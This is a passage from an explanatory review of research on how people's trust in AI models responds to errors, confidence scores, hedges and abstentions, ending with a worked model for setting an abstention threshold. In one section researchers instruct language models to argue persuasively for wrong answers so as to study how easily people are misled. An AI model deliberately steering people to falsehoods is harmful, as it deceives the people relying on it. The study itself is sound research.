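Participants bid less when there were more errors. They bid $0.23 on average after errors on easy tasks and $0.25 after errors on hard tasks, which was not a significant difference (*p* = 0.161). Even when there were several errors, those on easy tasks did not lower bids significantly more than those on hard tasks.

Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect a gap of about $0.05, and their estimate has a standard error of about $0.01. The results are compatible with no penalty for easy-task errors, but also with a penalty of about $0.03, which would be half the drop from one error to five.

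Bids may also be an insensitive measure of trust. If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just watched, its value to them would have been $0.45 with one error and $0.25 with five, a drop of 20 cents. Their bids fell by only six cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they had reason to expect worse results than in the demonstration, but that doesn't obviously explain why they reacted so little to the number of errors.

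Two other results point towards a penalty for easy-task errors. Before and after the task, participants rated how useful they expected AI to be, for instance whether it made them more productive. Easy-task errors hurt these ratings more, by 0.09 points (*p* = 0.036). The test checked only for a difference in the predicted direction, and a test for a difference in either direction would give a *p*-value of about 0.07.

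The second result is that, among people who saw five errors, those who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid significantly less when the errors fell on easy diagrams. People who followed AI more closely did not. After five easy-task errors, the first group's bids were $0.09 below everyone else's. Anthis's team corrected for multiple comparisons, but the analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a new test. It would fit Dreyfuss and Raux's account, since people who have heard a lot about AI may already know that it fails at unexpected tasks.

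To explain the overall result, Anthis and her co-authors distinguish **alignment** from **clarity**. Alignment is how well a tool's strengths and weaknesses match what the user expected. Clarity is how sure the user is of what they are. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, though it is nothing like a person, because they know exactly what it can do. Participants in the experiment could learn that a tool failed on simple diagrams about as easily as they could learn that it failed on complex ones. They could bid accordingly in either case, so the poor match with their expectations may not have mattered much.

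On this view, the car wash reply is more troubling than a failure on a simple diagram because it leaves the bookkeeper unsure which questions to avoid. Anthis's team propose testing this by making the pattern of errors harder to see. They expect unclear patterns to reduce use more than unexpected ones.

The two studies also define their errors differently. Dreyfuss and Raux varied how absurd the answer was, while Anthis's team varied how easy the task was. Leaving an arrow out of a diagram of three boxes is an error on an easy task, but few people would call it ridiculous. The results are therefore compatible, since absurd answers may reduce trust more than other errors even if ordinary failures on easy tasks do not. Madhavan's experiments fit this reading less well, because a missed target isn't absurd either, but the people using the aid in those experiments were doing the task themselves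 and could see what it had missed.

### Large misses and algorithm aversion

Research on forecasting suggests that people may even prefer rare large errors to frequent small ones. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020), nine studies with 4,820 participants found that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to error, so each extra unit of error bothers them less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and by 12 (Chicago Booth, *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*).

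Suppose the annoyance an error causes equals the square root of the error. A forecaster who is off by 4 on each of 25 occasions causes 25 × 2 = 50 units of annoyance. Another, who is exactly right 24 times and off by 100 once, causes 10 units. Both have a total error of 100, but the second causes a fifth as much annoyance.

Participants choosing between two forecasting models with the same average performance preferred the one more likely to make a near-perfect forecast, although it was also more likely to miss badly. In one experiment, they paid more for such a model even though its expected earnings were the same as those of the alternatives.

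This does not imply that users will forgive an assistant's rare absurd errors if its other answers are exactly right, because a large miss in a forecast is not necessarily a sign of incompetence. A good forecaster can be far out on next quarter's sales because a factory burned down, and Dietvorst and Bharti were especially interested in matters that nobody can predict well. Good and poor forecasters both make large misses on such matters, so by the earlier calculation a miss should hardly change anyone's opinion of a forecaster. Unpredictable events can't explain the advice to walk to the car wash, so that error gives users more reason to doubt the assistant.

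This line of research, by contrast, began with five studies in which people became especially averse to an algorithm after watching it perform, even when they had watched it beat a human forecaster (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants lost confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person who made the same mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term **algorithm aversion**, which *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) defines as a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better.

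One possible explanation, based on Dietvorst and Bharti's results, is that people expect a human forecaster to be perfect some of the time and an algorithm to be consistently slightly wrong. In their experiments, participants were more likely to choose their own forecasts over an algorithm's when the subject was less predictable, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

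It is unclear how far this applies to AI assistants. The algorithms in the 2015 studies were statistical forecasting rules, which only produce a number. An AI assistant does many tasks, so a bookkeeper who loses confidence in its practical advice can still use it for formulas.

### Harm and timing

Severe errors reduced trust more than mild ones in several experiments, although the size of the difference depended on the setting. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI system classify 14 images. In most groups, the system made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous, while the other groups saw no mistakes. The mistake came first,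 last or at a random point, and an earlier panel of 117 people had judged it severe or mild.

On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.03 in the severe groups and 3.27 in the mild groups. Both averages include people who saw no mistake, so they don't isolate the effect of the errors. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last.

The effect was clearest in the military setting, where a severe mistake at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no mistake. In the social media setting, the drop was 0.55 points and was not statistically significant. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistakes, severity and timing each still affected trust, but the evidence that they strengthened each other's effect was weaker (*p* = 0.08). Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, so the figures for particular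 combinations are rough.

One participant wrote that the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". Others who saw an early mistake said the correct answers afterwards had won them over. Participants rated their trust straight after the last image, so the study doesn't show how long the effect of a late mistake would have lasted.

Smith, Amo and Gonzalez found a similar effect of severity among more than 300 working adults (reported in Manne, 2025, *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI*). They described workplace scenarios in which an AI system made no errors, minor errors or major errors. Participants tended to forgive minor errors, especially if the system had been described as highly competent. Trust fell sharply after major errors, however the system had been described. Participants were reacting to imagined errors, and people may behave differently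 when they have work to finish.

The same error can also reduce trust more if the user follows the advice. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to pick which of two pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, participants made a choice, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

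When participants chose correctly and the aid then recommended the wrong picture, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one. This may limit how much trust absurd errors lose, because people are unlikely to follow advice they can see is ridiculous.

The same experiment indirectly tests the effect of errors on easy tasks. Among people who ended with the wrong answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if they had known the right one at first and by 4.2 if they hadn't. Madhavan's team would predict a difference in this direction, but it is small and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

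### Errors that the system was sure of

An error can reduce trust in both a system's answers and its stated confidence. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. The 297 participants each saw 60 questions, along with an AI system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that decision and then learned the result. The researchers invented questions that nobody could answer from knowledge, so participants could rely only on the confidence score and their experience of the system.

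In the control group, 70% of the system's answers were right, and the right ones usually came with higher confidence. Another group saw the same kind of answers except for questions 11 to 15, which were all wrong and had confidence scores between 70% and 100%. The group that saw these confident errors bet less on average (five cents, against seven in the control group) and was worse at judging when the system was right (78% of the time, against 89%).

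A third group instead saw five right answers given with low confidence. This also lowered bets, but by less, even though a participant who relied on the confidence score would lose just as much either way. Over the rest of the game, participants earned about 5.2 cents per question in the control group, 4.2 after the unsure right answers and 4.0 after the confident errors, so needless doubt reduced earnings nearly as much as confident errors did. The confident errors may have lowered bets more partly because they were five wrong answers in a row, which the other groups were unlikely to see.

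Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Change in bets (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Right judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8 | 92% |
| 1 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.4 | 88% |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 82% |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.3 | 90% |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 86% |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.8 | 84% |

A single confident error had no clear effect on bets, though with about 30 people in most groups, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that one confident mistake is enough to ruin trust, at least when people can't see anything absurd about it. Bets stopped falling after about five confident errors, but earnings kept falling, from 4.0 cents per question after five errors to 3.7 after seven and 2.9 after nine.

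Distrust spread from one subject to another. In a further test with 62 people, the game mixed trivia with maths, and the system made confident errors in only one of them. Bets dropped by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Trust was partly specific, in Lee and See's terms, because it fell more on the subject where the system had failed, but the drop on the other subject was still more than half as large.

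### How trust recovers

In the betting game, people's judgement recovered better than their willingness to bet. Late in the game, participants who had seen five confident errors judged the answers almost as well as the control group, but they still bet about a cent and a half less. This caution cost them money because a bet could win or lose the same amount, so anyone more than 50% sure of a decision would earn the most on average by betting the full ten cents.

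*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) found nearly the opposite pattern. In its experiments, 131 people sorted images, either telling photographs from AI-generated pictures or putting geometric shapes into two categories. They received advice they believed came from an AI system. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Over the next 72, its accuracy fell to 75%, then 60% and then 45%, and for the last 72 it returned to 90%.

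Participants' stated trust did not clearly change when the system's accuracy first fell to 75%, but it dropped as the advice got worse and stayed low even after 72 images with good advice. Their performance also fell while the advice was bad, but it returned to its earlier level once the advice improved. Participants then said they were using the advice as much as before, even though they still said they trusted the system less.

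The two studies' results may differ because participants had different information. People who sorted images could compare the advice with what they saw. Participants in the betting game depended on the confidence scores, and they had seen from the errors that those scores could be misleading.

Slow recovery can be useful. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start and then worked correctly for either 5 or 20 faults. The other half had the same run of correct diagnoses without the early failure. At the end, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis.

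The researchers tracked trust over time in the two groups with the longer run. The early failure caused a sharp drop in trust, which recovered slowly over the following faults but never reached the other group's level. Participants who had seen the failure checked 97.4% of the information they needed to confirm each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Across all four groups, 2 of the 44 people who had seen an early failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. These numbers are small, but one early, visible error may make people less likely to accept a later one.

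These studies often describe trust as easy to lose and hard to regain. In the picture-recognition experiment, a wrong recommendation lowered trust about three times as much as a right one raised it. That imbalance doesn't show that people overreact, because accurate trust in a mostly reliable aid requires one. An aid that is right 80% of the time gives four right recommendations for every wrong one, so if a user's trust is already at the correct level, each error should lower it about four times as much as each success raises it. With a smaller ratio, trust would drift upwards even though the aid had not changed.

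### Which properties the experiments varied

An error can be rare, confident, obvious or harmful, and most of these experiments varied only one or two of those properties. A dash means the researchers did not vary the property.

| Experiment | How often errors occurred | Stated confidence | How obvious the error was | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madhavan and colleagues | – | – | Easy or difficult targets | – |
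| Dreyfuss and Raux (parenting chatbot) | – | – | More or less reasonable answers | – |
| Anthis and colleagues | 1, 3 or 5 in 10 | – | Simple or complex diagrams | – |
| Dietvorst and Bharti | Chance of a near-perfect forecast | – | – | Size of the miss |
| Freel and colleagues | 0 or 1 in 14 | – | – | Severe or mild |
| Smith and colleagues | Some or none | – | – | Major or minor |
| Yang and colleagues (2021) | 10%, 20% or 30% | – | Whether the person had known the answer | Whether the final answer was wrong |
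| Dhuliawala and colleagues | 0 to 9 confident errors in 60 | High or low | – | – |
| *Interacting with fallible AI* | 10% to 55% | – | – | – |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Early failure or none | – | – | – |

None of these studies compared rare absurd errors with frequent mild ones that did the same total harm. Dietvorst and Bharti came closest by keeping average performance equal and varying how the errors were spread, but their errors were numbers that were off by larger or smaller amounts. Dreyfuss and Raux compared absurd errors with more reasonable ones, but showed people two of each, so the absurd errors were no rarer.

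A direct test could give one group an assistant that makes 20 mild errors per 1,000 answers, each costing the user a dollar, and another group an assistant that makes a single absurd error costing 20 dollars. Participants would have to use their assistant for weeks, because few of them would meet the absurd error in a half-hour session. Laboratory studies avoid this problem by making errors common. The parents who saw Dewey's worst answers saw two of them in five conversations, and the lowest error rate in the diagram experiment was one in ten. If a real assistant gives an absurd answer once in 10,000 replies, a user who sees one has usually seen many sensible answers first, and no experiment here shows how much that history would reduce the loss of trust.

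## How stated confidence and abstentions change what people check

In most of the experiments where people lost trust after an error, they knew about the error because the researchers told them the right answer or they could see the mistake themselves. But a bookkeeper who gets a plausible but wrong tax deadline finds out only if she looks the date up or the tax office writes to her. Until then, she counts the reply as another correct answer.

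### Errors that nobody notices

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues report four experiments on reliance with and without feedback. People first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. After each conversation they answered the question again.

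The third experiment, with 420 students, is the clearest test. On the first four questions, one assistant always argued for the right answer and another always argued for the wrong one. Some students learned the right answer after every question and others never did. On the fifth question every assistant argued for a wrong answer, and the researchers picked a question that the student had got right with high confidence (95% on average). The table gives the share of students who gave up their right answer after talking to the assistant:

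| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who got feedback relied much less on the assistant with the bad record. The 67% is also a concern, because those students had good reason to trust their assistant and gave up a right answer because of it. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference. More students followed the assistant that had always been wrong, but that gap could easily be chance (*p* = 0.35).

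Students were easier to sway when they were unsure. In the first two experiments, the last question was one they had answered with little confidence, and the assistant was right about it half the time. With feedback, 95% of students adopted the answer of an assistant that had always been right, and 61% adopted the answer of one that had been wrong four times in a row, even though that group rated its assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

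Jones and colleagues instructed the models to be as persuasive as possible and offered no reward for accuracy, so the percentages may overstate how often people accept an ordinary assistant's errors. Of the students who had a conversation with the assistant, 42% gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line hint with its answer.

People are especially likely to miss an error when it is an omission. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a description of one social situation, along with a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. For some people, the researchers had removed a necessary step from the reasoning, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement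 with the verdict and their trust in the system.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Missed the error and gave a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 13.0% |

A high rating here means at least 5 out of 7 for either agreement or trust, so the last column measures what people said rather than what they did. Missed errors with high ratings were about twice as common for omissions as for contradictions or invented details, because people missed more omissions. Among people who missed an error, the share who gave a high rating was similar for all three kinds: about 45% for omissions, 47% for contradictions and 39% for invented details.

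People who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.1 out of 7, about the same as people whose case had no error (3.2). Those who reported an error rated their trust at 2.0. Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six models. Some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to need stating, in which case the omission was hardly a fault.

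Absurd errors differ from all of these because people don't need feedback to recognise them. The bookkeeper already knows that she can't wash a car she has left at home. If she trusts her assistant too much, the car wash reply may do more to correct that than a dozen wrong deadlines she never catches. The parenting chatbot experiment supports this, since trust in the chatbot fell more after less reasonable answers.

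One of Jones's results points the other way. Without feedback, students in the third experiment accepted the assistant's view in 81% of early disagreements when it argued for the truth, but in only 48% when it argued for a falsehood. They could often tell that something was wrong, yet those who had faced four falsehoods were no more wary on the last question. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to blame the assistant. That would have been sensible, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence in these experiments were wrong. The car wash reply leaves much less doubt that the assistant is at fault. But no experiment has directly tested whether an absurd error corrects overtrust that subtle errors leave in place.

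### Showing a confidence score

A developer who can't remove every error can at least show users which answers are doubtful. Doing so affects how people behave, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a suggestion from a simulated AI system labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The system was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, which made it better than most people, since participants in a pilot study got about 26% right on their own.

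The researchers called a suggestion well calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw well-calibrated suggestions and by 2 points after miscalibrated ones.

These figures compare different puzzles that the same people solved, not two systems. Anyone who accepts confident suggestions and ignores hesitant ones will do well on the first kind of puzzle and badly on the second, so the result mainly shows that people follow the stated confidence. The design also tests ranking more than calibration, because it varied whether right answers got higher confidence than wrong ones. All participants saw the puzzles in the same order, and differences in difficulty may account for some of the gap.

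People also rated high-confidence suggestions as more useful than low-confidence ones (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence was justified made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A developer who adjusted a confidence display to please users would therefore be tempted to make it show higher confidence, whatever the system's accuracy.

In Li, Yang and colleagues' 2024 study, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, each of 126 participants used a single AI system that behaved consistently throughout. They guessed whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the system's answer and its stated confidence as a percentage, and then made a final decision. The system was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

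Few participants noticed when the system's confidence percentages were inaccurate. Participants using the overconfident system accepted more wrong advice than the calibrated group (a misuse rate of 41%, against 28%), while those using the underconfident system rejected more correct advice (a disuse rate of 83%, against 73%). Both groups benefited less from the system's help than the calibrated group did.

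The researchers then tested warnings on another 126 participants, who read that their system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. The participants also practised on ten photographs, learning whether each of their answers was right and, afterwards, how accurate the system had been.

| Average stated confidence | Noticed the problem, no warning | Accuracy gain, no warning | Noticed the problem, with warning | Accuracy gain, with warning |
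|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 6.5 points | 76% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | – | 11.9 points | – | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 7.2 points | 74% | 8.0 points |

The warning made most people aware of the problem but did not clearly improve their results. With the overconfident system, the misuse rate fell from 41% to 32%, but the disuse rate rose from 73% to 80%. People's trust in its accuracy fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although its answers were as accurate as before.

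Warned participants seem to have become more suspicious of the system in general, rather than subtracting ten points from the overconfident system's percentages or adding ten to the underconfident one's. Users of the underconfident system had reason to follow it more once warned, but the share of advice they adopted hardly changed (40% without the warning, 45% with it). The warning's example may not have helped, because it described a gap of 20 points when the real gap was 10. Li and colleagues combined the warning with feedback and recruited the warned group separately, so the experiment can't isolate the warning's effect.

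Correcting the confidence score is probably easier than teaching people to adjust for it. A developer who has enough questions with known answers can recalibrate the score before anyone sees it. Both calibrated groups gained about 12 points without having to adjust anything.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Most assistants don't show a confidence score, so users have to judge an answer from the text around it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, asked how likely each answer was to be right, and compared those estimates with the models' internal confidence.

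For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal scores ranked the right one higher about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers ranked it higher 59% to 60% of the time, not much better than chance. The internal scores therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that their explanations failed to convey. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, which lowered the models' accuracy to between 50% and 63%. This may have made readers look more overconfident than they would be with everyday questions.

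Longer explanations increased readers' confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations (around 100 words for two of the models), readers ranked the right answer above the wrong one 54% of the time. They did so 57% of the time when they saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could be due to chance.

Steyvers and colleagues then examined the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" goes with low scores and "I am sure" with high ones. They selected the cases in their data where the wording happened to fit, rather than running a separate experiment. In those cases, readers' estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

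But their own answers did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the person can find a better one. The bookkeeper can look up a tax deadline, but someone answering a physics quiz from memory may do best to accept the doubtful answer.

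Tone also affects how closely people read. In Park's experiment, 41% of people reported an error when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 47% when the tone was neutral and 50% when it was hedged. Their agreement and trust hardly changed, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the effect.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

The wording of a hedge may also matter. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Participants could use any source, and three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine. Its replies were right on four questions and wrong on the other four.

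One group saw replies without hedges. In the second group, half the replies opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and in the third, half opened with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI system, so its agreement figure measures how often people reached the system's answers on their own.

| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
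|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI system | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction that were not statistically significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the results don't prove that first-person hedges work better. People did want to use the system more when the hedges were impersonal. A company that cares about repeat visits might prefer that version, even though it may do less to protect users from errors.

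The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether a reply was right. Caution helped because the system was wrong half the time. If it had been right on 95% of questions, random hedges would mostly have made people doubt correct answers.

In the first-person group, people were about equally accurate on hedged replies (75.7%) and unhedged ones (73.6%). This suggests that the hedges made them more careful with every reply. They also responded to individual hedges, and reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged replies and 23% of unhedged ones.

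### When the system passes the question on

Abstention goes further than a hedge because the user gets no answer. Developers often estimate its value from past data by combining the system's accuracy on the questions it answers with people's usual accuracy on the rest. This assumes that people handle a question the same way whether or not they know a machine has declined it, but two experiments suggest that they don't.

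*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. A program decides whether each photograph contains an animal and passes those it is unsure about to people. On past data, the program was right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time. A perfect division of the work between them would have reached 99.4%.

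Each participant in the experiment judged 80 photographs on which the AI model would have deferred. For 20 of them, participants saw no message. For another 20, they were told only that the model had deferred. For the rest, they saw either the model's prediction alone or the prediction and a message that the model had deferred. Participants were most accurate when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction.

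People may have looked more carefully because they learned from the message that a photograph was hard. Those who saw the prediction could rely on it instead, but the researchers had chosen photographs on which the program was right only half the time. This result is evidence against partial abstention, at least when the accompanying guess is no better than chance. A guess that is right 70% of the time might still be useful.

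The second experiment found a less welcome effect, an increase in false negatives. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. An AI model gave a separate score for each condition.

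Clinicians treated three patients without the model and six with it. One group saw all the model's scores. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong score and a few right ones with the message "the model defers to you". The test favoured abstention, because a real system could not identify its own errors so reliably.

For conditions where the model was likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without the model and 50% of the time when they saw its mostly wrong scores. Their accuracy partly recovered when the model abstained. But clinicians who saw the deferral message also left more conditions untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. The researchers note that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment for these patients.

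Before starting, the clinicians had to confirm they understood that a deferral was not a prediction that the condition was absent. Some may still have read it that way. If the screen marks pneumonia as likely and shows nothing on heart failure, a clinician could easily treat the pneumonia without considering heart failure. A bookkeeper could similarly overlook the third part of a tax question if an assistant answered only the other two, although nobody has tested this. Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to an abstention, but Jabbour and colleagues show that the loss depends partly on how people interpret it.

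Both experiments measured decisions, but neither tested whether abstentions change how much people trust the answers a system does give. In principle, a user who sees a system decline hard questions has some reason to trust its other answers more, because a good threshold makes those answers more reliable. That extra trust would be a mistake with a model like DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy fell as its confidence rose.

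### Too many abstentions

Frequent abstention makes work for people. The bookkeeper in the earlier example spends ten minutes looking something up when the assistant abstains and forty minutes repairing an error. If the developer raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95, the assistant abstains on 200 more of the 1,000 questions, and looking those up takes her about 33 hours. The assistant would have answered only 20 of them wrong, and repairing those errors would have taken her about 13 hours.

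The calculation above uses invented figures, but Kim's experiment measured how much time hedges add. People with the impersonal version spent 2.23 minutes on each question when the reply was hedged and 1.84 minutes when it was not.

The other cost is that people may stop taking the signal seriously. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever somebody makes toast, the household will sooner or later take out the battery. The table treats each abstention as a warning and counts how many of the withheld answers would really have been wrong:

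| Threshold | Abstentions | Would have been wrong | Share of warnings justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 200 | 84 | 42% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 104 | 26% |

The scores in this example are perfectly calibrated, so the needless warnings come only from the strict threshold. Most users would never know the warnings were needless, because they don't see the withheld answers. But a user can often get a withheld answer by rephrasing the question or asking for a best guess. At the strictest setting, that guess would be right 74% of the time, and she would learn from each correct guess that she can ignore the assistant's "I don't know". She might also switch to an assistant that always answers.

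That reasoning comes from studies of alarms and automation. In Madhavan's target-search experiments, for example, false alarms lowered trust about as much as misses did. Too many alerts may also explain why clinicians disregarded so much sound advice in the trial described earlier, but the trial did not test this. The hedging experiment comes closer to testing the idea with an AI assistant, since half of the replies carried a warning, but eight questions are too few to show whether people would learn to skip over the warnings.

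The comparison with alarms fits hedges better than abstentions. A reader can ignore "I'm not sure" and use the answer that follows, but after a plain "I don't know" she has to do something to get one, even if she only asks again.

### Errors too rare to look for

An assistant that abstains well brings the opposite problem, **complacency**, where people check too little because the system is nearly always right. Some reduction in checking is reasonable. Suppose the bookkeeper takes one minute to check an answer, checking catches every error, and an error that gets through loses her forty minutes. Checking every answer then saves time only if more than one in forty (2.5%) is wrong. In the 1,000-question example, the error rate among answers is 4% at a threshold of 0.75 and 2% at 0.95, so she should check every answer at the lower threshold and none at the higher one.

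This holds only while errors are about equally harmful. If a wrong deadline could lead to a penalty that takes forty hours to sort out, a one-minute check is worthwhile even when just one answer in a thousand is wrong. Complacency becomes dangerous when people keep a habit that suits minor errors in situations where errors are serious. People also get less warning of the remaining errors, because a strict threshold leaves only those with high confidence scores.

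Still, a stricter threshold can reduce the number of errors that get past the bookkeeper, even if she stops checking. At the strictest threshold, the assistant makes 12 errors instead of 116. If she checks nothing, all 12 get past her, which is worse than before only if she used to catch more than 104 of the 116, or about 90%. That seems unlikely when so many of the errors are plausible, though the comparison leaves out any mistakes she makes on the 400 questions she now has to answer herself.

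The best evidence on complacency comes from automation, such as the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* and the spacecraft simulation. In the simulation, people who had never seen the diagnostic aid fail were more likely to accept its final wrong diagnosis.

For language models, the closest test is again the third experiment by Jones's team. After feedback confirmed that four of the assistant's answers were correct, 67% of students accepted a wrong one, compared with 38% of students whose assistant had been just as accurate but who never learned this. Knowing that an assistant has been right therefore seems to make people more likely to accept its next error, even after only four answers. The experiment is weak evidence about attention that fades over months of use. The students were also arguing with an assistant that openly disagreed with them, whereas a user who asks for a deadline usually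 has no answer of her own to defend.

People may stop checking an AI system's answers while its errors are still common. In Kim's experiment, 93% of people without the AI system said they had searched the internet for their answers, compared with 19% of those who saw its unhedged replies. About three-quarters of the people who saw unhedged replies did say they had read the sources it linked to. The system was wrong on half of the questions, and people who used it without hedges did worse than those who had no AI system.

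## Setting an abstention policy for an AI assistant

An office that uses an assistant cares about the mistakes in its finished work, whoever made them. A strict threshold removes some of the assistant's mistakes but leaves more questions to people, who make mistakes of their own. It may also change how carefully people check the answers the assistant still gives.

### Counting everyone's errors

Three more assumptions, all invented for illustration, extend the 1,000-question example to the people in the office. They get 15% of the questions they answer themselves wrong. They check half of the assistant's answers. When they check a wrong answer, they correct it 80% of the time, so they correct 40% of the assistant's errors overall.

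At a threshold of 0.75, the assistant makes 32 errors in 800 answers, and on average 19.2 of them go uncaught. People answer the other 200 questions and get 30 wrong, for a total of 49.2 joint errors.

| Threshold | Assistant's errors that get through | People's own errors | Joint errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 0 | 69.6 |
| 0.5 | 40.8 | 12 | 52.8 |
| 0.75 | 19.2 | 30 | 49.2 |
| 0.95 | 7.2 | 60 | 67.2 |

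The strictest threshold cuts the assistant's own errors from 116 to 12, but the office ends up with almost as many errors as it would with no threshold.

A short formula gives the best threshold. Let *h* be the share of questions that people get wrong on their own, and *s* the share of the assistant's errors that they catch. An answer with probability *q* of being wrong adds *q*(1 − *s*) joint errors on average, and passing the question to a person adds *h*. The assistant should therefore answer only if its confidence is above

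*t* = 1 − *h*/(1 − *s*).

With *h* at 0.15 and *s* at 0.4, *t* is 0.75. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Changed assumption | Best of the four thresholds | Joint errors |
|---|---|---|
| People err on 5% of questions | 0.95 | 27.2 |
| People err on 25% of questions | 0.5 | 60.8 |
| People err on 20% of the 120 harder questions and 30% of the 80 hardest | 0.5 | 64.8 |
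| People check nothing | 0.75 | 62.0 |
| People check every answer | None | 23.2 |

The best threshold depends most on how accurately people answer the questions they receive. A single error rate of 15% probably overestimates their accuracy, because questions that are hard for the assistant may be hard for them too. The amount of checking matters less, since the best of the four thresholds stays at 0.75 until people check more than 62.5% of the answers. If they check everything, the assistant should answer everything, though checking 1,000 answers might take more time than the assistant saves.

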